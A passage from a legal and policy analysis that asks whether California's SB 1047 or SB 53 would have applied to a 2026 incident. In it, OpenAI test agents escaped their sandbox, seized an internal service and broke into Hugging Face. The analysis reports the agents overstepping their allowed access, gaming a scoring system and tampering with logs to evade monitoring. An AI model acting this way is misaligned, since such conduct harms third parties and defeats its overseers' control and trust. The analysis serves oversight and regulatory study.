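The breach fits the first and third ways. OpenAI's staff asked the agents to solve hacking exercises, but not to attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* draws the same distinction. A request to pass a test does not normally include permission to steal the answers, so OpenAI could only weakly argue that the agents acted at a user's request because they were pursuing the task it had set them. The third way is easier to show, because the sandbox was the main control and it failed.

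The harder part of the definition is whether the breach increased the risk of a critical harm. The breach did not cause the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that a critical harm required. The bill's category for cyberattacks covered only those on critical infrastructure, which may not include Hugging Face. But another category covered damage on the same scale by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime under the state's Penal Code. California makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, so a much larger version of the July breach could have qualified. The actual breach could therefore have met this part of the definition if it made such an event more likely.

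That depends on whether "increases" in SB 1047 covers events that only reveal a higher risk, the way a failed smoke alarm test reveals that a house is less safe than its owner thought. If it does, the breach clearly qualified, because it showed that models could break out of a test and attack a real company without human direction. But the word more naturally requires the event itself to raise the risk.

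Even on this stricter reading there is a fair case. For about two days the agents had administrator-level access to systems that many AI developers rely on. They passed stolen credentials to one another and put some of Hugging Face's private data in public repositories. Each of these made large-scale damage more likely than it had been on 10 July, if only briefly. However, the agents were trying to get test answers, with no sign that they were trying to destroy anything, and Hugging Face contained them. A change in probability from one in ten million to one in a million is still an increase, but OpenAI could have asked how anyone would demonstrate it.

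The definition sets no minimum for the increase, so the breach more likely than not met it. A lawyer advising OpenAI would also have noticed that filing a report was much easier than defending a decision not to file one.

### Which duties applied during a test

SB 1047 imposed different duties at different stages of a model's development and use, as Communications of the ACM explains. The stage matters here because the breach happened during testing. Section 22603(a) listed what a developer had to do before it began training. Sections 22603(b) and (c) applied later, and only if the developer made the model available to others or used it for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to compliance with the law.

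The duties in (a) would have applied to OpenAI whether or not it released the research model. Four of them are relevant to the breach.

The first was to protect the model against unauthorised access and misuse. Its wording is mainly about outsiders gaining access to the model, so it is a poor fit for a model that escapes and attacks others.

OpenAI would also have needed the ability to shut down its covered models promptly and completely. After the discovery on 20 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the family on 29 July. Whether nine days is "prompt" is debatable, but the more important decision came on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the run and chose not to. SB 1047 required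 a developer to write down the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, but let the developer choose those conditions.

The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol that described their protections and tests in enough detail for a third party to see whether staff had followed them. The protocol had to address risks from developing and operating a model throughout its life cycle, which includes internal tests. Developers also had to make a senior employee responsible for compliance.

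Finally, (a)(8) required developers to take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm. This is the broadest duty and the best basis for saying that OpenAI should have built a stronger sandbox. But it covered only critical harm. A developer could have been careless about the theft of a few code repositories and still have taken reasonable care to avoid a $500 million disaster.

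Most of the duties in (b) would not have applied, because ExploitGym was an evaluation. OpenAI would not have had to assess beforehand whether the research model could cause critical harm, or put safeguards in place against it. The ban in (c) on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have applied either. This exemption makes sense, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and some tests require removing safeguards. But the exemption also covered a duty that was highly relevant to the July breach. Section (b)(4) required reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions back to it, and Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it.

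The attorney general could have challenged the exemption on two grounds. First, the evaluation had to be "reasonable", and a court might have found that it no longer was when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal service. Second, the exemption included the word "exclusively". OpenAI's staff used the research model for internal research, and (b) and (c) would have applied to it if any of that work was about something other than the model itself. OpenAI would have had to meet the duties in (b) before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol commercially, but it is unclear whether those duties would then have governed a later test with the safeguards removed.

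The audit would probably not have been due by July 2026. SB 1047 required developers to "annually retain" an outside auditor from 1 January 2026 but set no date for the first report, so a developer that hired one in December 2026 could have claimed to be on time. The state's audit rules were not due until 1 January 2027, so an early auditor would have had to rely on general best practice. OpenAI might well have had an auditor by July, but the auditor might not have finished, let alone found the weakness.

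### The same facts under SB 53

SB 53 was in force during the breach, so whether it applied is a legal question rather than a counterfactual one. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. None of these happened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that late amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

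The fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied each of these elements to the breach and found all of them uncertain.

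On deception, they noted in July that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the inquiry with the same title, says the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats. Greenblatt also says they tried to tamper with logs, which is a fairly clear attempt to subvert monitoring.

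KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read its exception for evaluations more narrowly. The text supports their reading, because it excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking.

Arnold and Llerena thought the third element, increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and a breach with little financial loss and no injuries falls far short of a billion-dollar disaster. The same objection applies less strongly to SB 1047. SB 53 requires a *material* increase in risk as well as deception, while SB 1047 required only a demonstrable increase, and autonomous behaviour or a failure of controls would have qualified without deception.

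Bailey (2026) concluded without qualification in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the breach would not have triggered a report in California, New York or Illinois. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the California reports, took the same view at the hearing on 10 August. Its view carries weight because it administers the reporting system, but it spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings on deception. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told the hearing that he could not yet give a legal classification of the incident. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August, six days before the hearing.

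OpenAI later asked California to change the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request suggests that OpenAI, too, saw a gap in SB 53.

In one respect, though, SB 53 fits the facts better than SB 1047. It requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. SB 1047's duties on use also covered internal work, but they exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and no clause specifically addressed models that circumvent oversight. SB 53 also allows the attorney general to seek a penalty when a large developer does not follow its own framework, whether or not the incident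 was reportable.

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Were the models covered? | Probably; the law required more than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Probably; the law requires more than 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Did safety duties reach internal tests? | Yes for the pre-training duties; mostly no for the duties on use and release | Yes, through the developer's own framework |
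| Was the breach reportable? | More likely than not | No, according to the emergency office; uncertain, according to Arnold and Llerena |
| Who receives the report, and when? | The attorney general, within 72 hours | The emergency office, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Was an outside audit due by July 2026? | Probably not | The law requires none |
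| What was the maximum civil penalty? | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

### When the report would have been due

SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general, starting when it learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after it disclosed this publicly. Even if the 72 hours had started with the alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July. For the breach itself, SB 1047 would not have required OpenAI to tell the attorney general any sooner than it told the public, although it would have made disclosure compulsory and a false report riskier.

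The bill could have made more difference if the earlier events were themselves reportable.

| What OpenAI knew | Report due | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team saw agents reach the internet without permission | About 29 May | Six weeks before the intrusion |
| 27 June: staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents | 30 June | Eleven days before the intrusion |
| 5 July: staff found that agents controlled an internal service | 8 July | Three days before the intrusion |
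| 20 July: OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | Ten days after the intrusion ended |

The first three events all involved autonomous behaviour and a failure of controls. But each would also have had to increase the risk of critical harm, and the case for that is weaker than it is for the breach. In May, agents used the internet when they should not have. By 5 July, they had created their own administrator account on a service inside OpenAI's research network and caused an outage. The July discovery is the best candidate, because a model that can take over its developer's systems and pass information to other agents is harder to contain. OpenAI could have replied that the risk had fallen again by the time a report was due, because it had found the problem, taken the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials.

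SB 1047 also referred to what "the developer" learned without specifying whether that included what an on-call engineer learned. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another in early July. The attorney general would have replied that a company cannot postpone a legal deadline by failing to pass information to its leaders. That argument is strong where staff had recorded the facts, as they had on 5 July, but weaker for May, when only one team had seen part of the activity.

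Even a report on 8 July would have gone only to the attorney general. The reporting clause did not require OpenAI to stop testing or to warn Hugging Face, which OpenAI had no particular reason to think was in danger. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order, but would have had three days to understand a technical report, identify a violation and persuade a judge. A report on 30 June would have left more time, but OpenAI had not yet discovered then that its agents had administrator-level control.

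### The size of the penalty

OpenAI has not disclosed what the computing power for its training runs cost, but on an illustrative run of $500 million the maximum penalties would be:

- First violation: 10 per cent of $500 million, or up to $50 million.
- Any later violation: 30 per cent of $500 million, or up to $150 million.
- SB 53: up to $1 million for each violation.

On these figures, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation is 50 times SB 53's. The attorney general could also have sought a court order and damages, including punitive damages.

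To win the $50 million, however, the attorney general would have had to prove first that OpenAI broke one of its duties, and second that this violation caused bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty therefore did not require a critical harm to have occurred. The second requirement looks provable, because the agents took private code and data from Hugging Face.

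The first step is harder. Missing the 23 July deadline would have been a violation, but it could not have caused a theft that ended on 13 July. The attorney general would have needed to show an earlier failure, such as a departure from OpenAI's own protocol or a lack of reasonable care under (a)(8). SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

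OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July would have counted against it on the last of these. Comparison with other developers might have helped OpenAI. Anthropic's witness told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. An outside evaluator had left the models' internet access open by mistake, so they had not broken out of a sandbox, but a court could still have concluded that weak containment was common in the industry. Under (a)(8), OpenAI could also have returned to its best argument, that a duty to guard against critical harm does not require a developer to prevent every break-in.

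Rob Bonta, the attorney general who would have had to make this case, has since sued OpenAI over the breach for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A penalty of $50 million is therefore the most that one possible lawsuit could have won, and OpenAI would probably have paid much less under SB 1047.

### How far Wiener's claim holds

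Wiener based his claim on "the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The structure of section 22603 is the best argument for him. Its drafters exempted reasonable evaluation from (b) and (c) but not from the pre-training duties, the audit clause or the reporting clause, and a court would normally treat that difference as deliberate. SB 1047 also required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. According to its opening findings, AI without proper human control could be used to create weapons of mass destruction and weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities". Nobody used OpenAI's models to create such a weapon, but an autonomous attack on another company by a model whose controls had failed is close to the loss of human control that the drafters feared.

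The objection to his argument is that the pathways all depend on one disputed phrase, so they give less protection than independent ones would. Autonomous behaviour and a failure of controls can each qualify as a safety incident, but only if they also increase the risk of critical harm. The broadest duty of care has the same limit. If a judge had decided that a theft of test answers was too remote from mass casualties or $500 million of damage, the reporting duty and the claim under (a)(8) would probably both have failed.

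Wiener still has the stronger argument about coverage. The pre-training duties would have applied to OpenAI if the models passed the size threshold, regardless of how anyone classified the July breach. He is probably also right that the bill covered the incident itself, but that would only have required a report by 23 July. SB 1047 could have alerted the state before the agents reached Hugging Face only if it also treated the takeover of an internal OpenAI service as a safety incident, which is the weakest part of the case for the bill.

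## Estimate how far developers would have changed their conduct

A law doesn't change the conduct of a developer that already does what it requires. Estimating SB 1047's effect therefore requires two probabilities for each duty: the probability b that the developer would have done what the duty requires without the bill, and the probability c that it would have done so if the bill had become law. The duty's effect on conduct is c − b, which can be largest where developers were unlikely to act without the bill. If a developer was already 90 per cent likely to publish a safety protocol, a duty to publish one could raise that probability by at most 10 percentage points.

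The baseline is hard to establish because it kept changing. Some companies may have made their 2023 and 2024 safety promises partly to head off regulation, in which case their "voluntary" conduct was already a response to bills like SB 1047. SB 53 changed the baseline in January 2026, and the Hugging Face breach changed it again. For a claim about July 2026, the right baseline is what OpenAI was doing under SB 53 before it knew about the breach. Conduct in 2024 and 2025 shows what companies did without such a law, and anything they adopted in autumn 2026 came too late to count.

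### What developers did without SB 1047

Publishing a safety protocol was common before any law required it. Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published one after the 2024 Seoul summit, though six others that had promised to, among them Mistral and Zhipu, did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so better protocols were feasible. Many of the promises used phrases such as "may consider", so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have kept them.

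SB 1047 required protocols detailed enough for a third party to check, so it could have changed what the protocols contained much more than whether they existed. But the scores measure only what companies wrote, and their engineers may have done more or less.

Some companies also weakened their promises. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to letting outside experts attack its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted documents. Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally in February 2026 and explained why at length. KQED reported that by July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines.

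*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, which Zhu counted separately. Language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall direction of the changes.

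A promise from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to conduct in 2026. An analyst who takes the Seoul commitments at face value will overestimate what developers would have done without SB 1047, and so underestimate the bill's effect. But the bill also let developers write and revise their own protocols, so they could have weakened those too. Its duty of reasonable care and its ban on unreasonably risky releases would still have applied, whatever the protocols said.

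Testing was widespread but patchy. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested a model both without its safeguards, which shows what it could do if misused, and with them, which shows whether they work. OpenAI did both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only tests without safeguards, and Google, for Gemini 1.5, reported only tests with them. Meta summarized in one sentence its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. SB 1047 did not explicitly require both kinds of test, though Bowen and colleagues thought the Board of Frontier Models might have asked for them in its guidance. A testing duty would thus have required more change from Meta than from OpenAI. In July 2026, the agents escaped from a test of dangerous capabilities, so a lack of testing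 was not the problem.

OpenAI's shutdown of the research model in July showed that it largely had the ability to shut a model down that SB 1047 demanded, but it seems to have lacked a firm rule on when to use it. The published frameworks were uneven on this too. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' procedures for escalating a problem, giving NVIDIA 75 per cent, partly for promising regular safety drills, and Google DeepMind and Meta 10 per cent or less. SB 1047 required written shutdown conditions, which might have made it harder for OpenAI's staff to let the run continue on 27 June, but OpenAI could have set the threshold too high for a suspicious network alert to meet.

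On whistleblowing, Anthropic scored 90 per cent for promising anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, while OpenAI scored 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without ruling out retaliation. SB 1047 could have made a real difference at OpenAI compared with no law, but not compared with SB 53. Employees with a legal right to speak up may also not feel able to use it. California's lawsuit over the breach accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the accusation. If OpenAI did discourage employees in 2026, it did so while SB 53's protections were in force, and similar clauses in SB 1047 would probably have done no better.

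Few developers had committed to the kind of outside audit that SB 1047 required. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised to let outsiders test its safeguards, but not to let anyone audit whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI made no firm commitment to an audit.

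### What SB 53 and the European code have changed

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework legally binding, so it offers some direct evidence of how companies react to a legal duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and Zhu found that its section on revisions follows SB 53 almost word for word. When Anthropic later revised its main safety policy, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document but did not mention this in its account of the changes.

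SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material modification to its framework. Zhu tested whether readers could identify each change from the developer's own account of a revision. In three revisions made before the law took effect, 60 per cent of the changes could not be fully identified this way. In five later revisions, 67 per cent could not. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made companies less open, but they give no sign that it made them more open. Zhu also found that xAI had published no account of a June 2026 revision containing 44 material changes. If xAI's revenue puts it above the law's threshold, that is hard to reconcile with the duty to justify changes, although SB 53 does not define a material modification.

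*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53, made in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, which OpenAI appeared not to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not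 say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI may well have been right about its own framework. But the dispute shows a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own written commitments, because the company benefits from writing them loosely. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general enforce an outside standard, reasonable care, though a court would have had to decide what that meant for a model whose autonomy nobody could measure.

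Nobody can easily settle Bauer-Kahan's doubt about whether companies are complying with SB 53, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) made this point nine months before she voiced her doubt, adding that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues more optimistically that developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published frameworks against them, but it concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check.

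OpenAI's later disclosures to California support the pessimists. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in International Business Times UK, pointed out that the figure was OpenAI's own count and did not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these incidents, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke the law, but it does suggest that companies keep quiet about incidents they have no duty to report. SB 1047's wider definition could have covered some of the 80, so reporting is one area where the bill might have changed conduct a good deal.

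Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a second set of duties under the EU's AI Act, and can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, reassess it at least every twelve months, and send in each update within five business days with a note of what changed and why. In December 2025, only months after the EU published the code, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' practices fell below its standard, and that companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. Because this assessment came so early, it is good evidence of companies' starting practices but weak evidence of how much the code will change them.

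Using either regime to predict the effect of a stricter law creates a selection problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that those that became law mirrored what the industry already did, while the strictest failed. Developers will change little under a law that mostly restates existing practice, so their response to it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that requires something new. Penalties also differ, and a developer that would ignore a $1 million fine might take a $50 million one seriously.

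SB 53 is more informative about how companies treat a duty that is only partly visible. Companies have published the documents it requires, which anyone can look up, and in the one public dispute so far, OpenAI interpreted an unclear safeguard in its own favour. Developers would probably have treated SB 1047's protocol duty in the same way, although SB 1047 would also have required an outside audit.

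### Outside review before and after the breach

An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor whatever materials the work reasonably needed, and send the results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed that requirement, and as of July 2026 California had not enacted an audit requirement for any kind of AI system. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other industry groups had objected to a related bill, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. This objection has some force for early 2026, when an auditor hired under SB 1047 would have had to invent much of the method. But SB 1047 would have given the profession its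 first guaranteed customers two years before Illinois does.

Even without mandatory audits, these companies have let outsiders examine their systems. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Voluntary review could therefore find real problems, but each company decided whether to take part, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have restricted evaluators'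 access and given them very little time.

The review that followed the breach had the same limits. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to its offices. They planned to stay for two days but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data. Greenblatt records that they took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. Their scope covered 18 days, but they spent most of their effort on 7 to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week. They did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, the earlier incidents in training, or the agents' takeover of the company's internal systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the review, though the reviewers said that,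 except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Those terms were reasonable for a quick study of how the agents behaved, but they excluded almost everything an SB 1047 auditor would have had to examine, such as who saw the warnings in May and June and what OpenAI's safety protocol told them to do. OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. A competent auditor with access to staff and records might have found that gap before July if the protocol promised such monitoring. If the protocol did not, OpenAI could have passed the audit and still suffered the breach.

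METR has asked for far more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents breaking out of tests, faking results or acting against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

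In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic published its terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would have this access, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

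Embedded assessors may well see more of a company's daily work than a yearly auditor would have. But the companies choose them, set the terms and can end the arrangement, and no statute requires the assessors to check compliance with a safety protocol. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication already threaten the assessors' independence, and argue that working on developers' terms leaves them open to capture. Timing matters most for SB 1047, because the assessors arrived after the breach and largely because of it. They therefore raise the baseline only for the years after July 2026, when a compulsory audit would have added less.

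### The Gujarat audit experiment

SB 1047 would have left each developer to hire its own auditor, giving the auditor a reason to please the client. The best experimental evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to have a yearly environmental audit and chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports the results of an alternative they tested with the state's regulator.

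The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, picked at random, stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

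This trial supports only one of the two audit systems it compared. SB 1047's audit resembled the old system, in which the plant picked the auditor and the auditor usually reported favorable results. The Illinois law also has the developer hire the auditor. The state's audit rules under SB 1047 might later have required more independence. A 2026 proposal for the state to assign auditors would come closer to the system that worked.

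How far the result carries over to AI is uncertain. A technician can recheck a plant's emissions by putting a probe in its chimney, but no comparable instrument can measure whether a sandbox was strong enough. This would make it harder to catch false reports about AI safety and to pay auditors for accuracy. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations are qualified to audit them. Those organisations have reputations to protect, which should make them more honest, but losing one of five clients would hurt an auditor more than losing one of a hundred. The researchers also changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, so the trial cannot show which change mattered most.

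The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants that broke the limits, so an honest report could lead to penalties. Under SB 1047, a bad audit alone would not have brought the large penalties. An honest audit might still have changed a developer's conduct through embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, but probably less than in Gujarat.

### Low, central and high estimates

To turn this evidence into numbers, an analyst should first describe the conduct as something an observer could have checked by a certain date, such as "OpenAI has an outside auditor at work by July 2026" rather than "OpenAI takes safety more seriously." The analyst should then estimate the baseline, relying most on observed conduct, less on the company's reports of what it did, and least on its promises, since developers have weakened their frameworks before.

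The analyst then makes three estimates of the same conduct under the law. The low estimate assumes the developer does the least its lawyers could defend, and the high estimate assumes the duty works as its drafters hoped. The central estimate should be closer to the high one when the duty is clear and outsiders can see whether the company has met it, and closer to the low one when only insiders can tell. The range should be wide enough that the analyst sees no more than about a 10% chance of the true value falling outside it.

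The table applies this method to OpenAI in July 2026, with SB 53 as the comparator. All the figures are percentage probabilities and are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Conduct | Without SB 1047 | With SB 1047 (low / central / high) | Change in points (low / central / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety protocol | 99 | 99 / 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Writes a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check | 20 | 25 / 45 / 70 | 5 / 25 / 50 |
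| Tests each new model with and without safeguards | 80 | 80 / 85 / 95 | 0 / 5 / 15 |
| Stops an internal test after a serious warning | 20 | 20 / 30 / 50 | 0 / 10 / 30 |
| Has an outside auditor checking its protocol | 5 | 30 / 60 / 85 | 25 / 55 / 80 |
| Has an employee who takes a safety concern to the state | 10 | 10 / 12 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 10 |

The estimated change is largest for the audit because OpenAI had nothing equivalent in place. The low estimate is only 30 per cent because the bill let a developer wait until December 2026 to hire an auditor. The low and high estimates for stopping a test are much closer together. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that after the breach OpenAI promised "more isolated" test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving agents. The high estimate is supported by the fact that OpenAI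 was evidently able to take these measures, and the low estimate by the fact that it promised them only after its agents had attacked another company.

The baselines are also uncertain, so it is worth testing how the estimates change with different ones. If OpenAI had a 25 per cent chance of accepting a full audit voluntarily by July, the central effect of the audit duty would fall from 55 points to 35. The effects in the rows should not be added together, because the same improvement could appear in three of them. An auditor would make a specific protocol more likely, and a specific protocol would give staff a clearer reason to stop a test.

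Which change in conduct matters most depends on the outcome. Hiring an auditor would have helped Hugging Face only if the audit had led OpenAI to strengthen its sandbox, watch its agents more closely or stop the run. For the breach, the row on stopping a test, with a central estimate of 10 points, is therefore more relevant than the row on hiring an auditor. Anyone who proposes a much higher figure has to explain what in SB 1047 would have led the staff who saw the alert on 27 June to decide differently.

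## Allow for lawsuits, federal pre-emption and successor laws

The estimates of developers' conduct assume that SB 1047 was in force, as written, in July 2026. Even if Newsom had signed it, courts, Congress or later legislators could have blocked or changed it. Despite the veto, California also has later statutes and much older ones that partly overlap with the bill. An analyst who ignores either fact will overestimate what the veto changed.

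### Whether the courts would have let it stand

Opponents raised First Amendment objections while the bill was still in the legislature. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "questionably constitutional" because courts treat programming language as protected speech. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) thought such objections weak, though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. They argued that a model's weights express nobody's ideas, since no human writes them and hardly anyone can interpret them. California would be restricting weights for what they do, much as a ban on fires in a dry year may also stop protesters from burning effigies. Both sides were discussing a draft that required developers to certify their models'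 safety. The final bill required reasonable care instead, which should have been easier to defend.

The duties to publish were more open to a First Amendment challenge, because they compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests a court might apply. The most lenient lets a state require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product. Under the middle test, the court considers whether the state demands more than it needs. Hardly any law survives the strictest test. Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he applied the middle test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is now on appeal.

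The same appeals court has already blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children, because it required businesses to give opinions. An AI developer would also be giving an opinion if it estimated the size of the risk from its model, though not if it described its shutdown procedure. SB 1047 would have sent the yearly assessment of possible critical harms to the attorney general rather than the public, which might have helped it survive a challenge. If a court had struck down the publishing duties, the duties to secure a model and be able to shut it down could have survived, since they regulate conduct. SB 53 also makes developers publish frameworks and risk assessments, so a ruling against compelled disclosure would have weakened both and barely changed the comparison between them.

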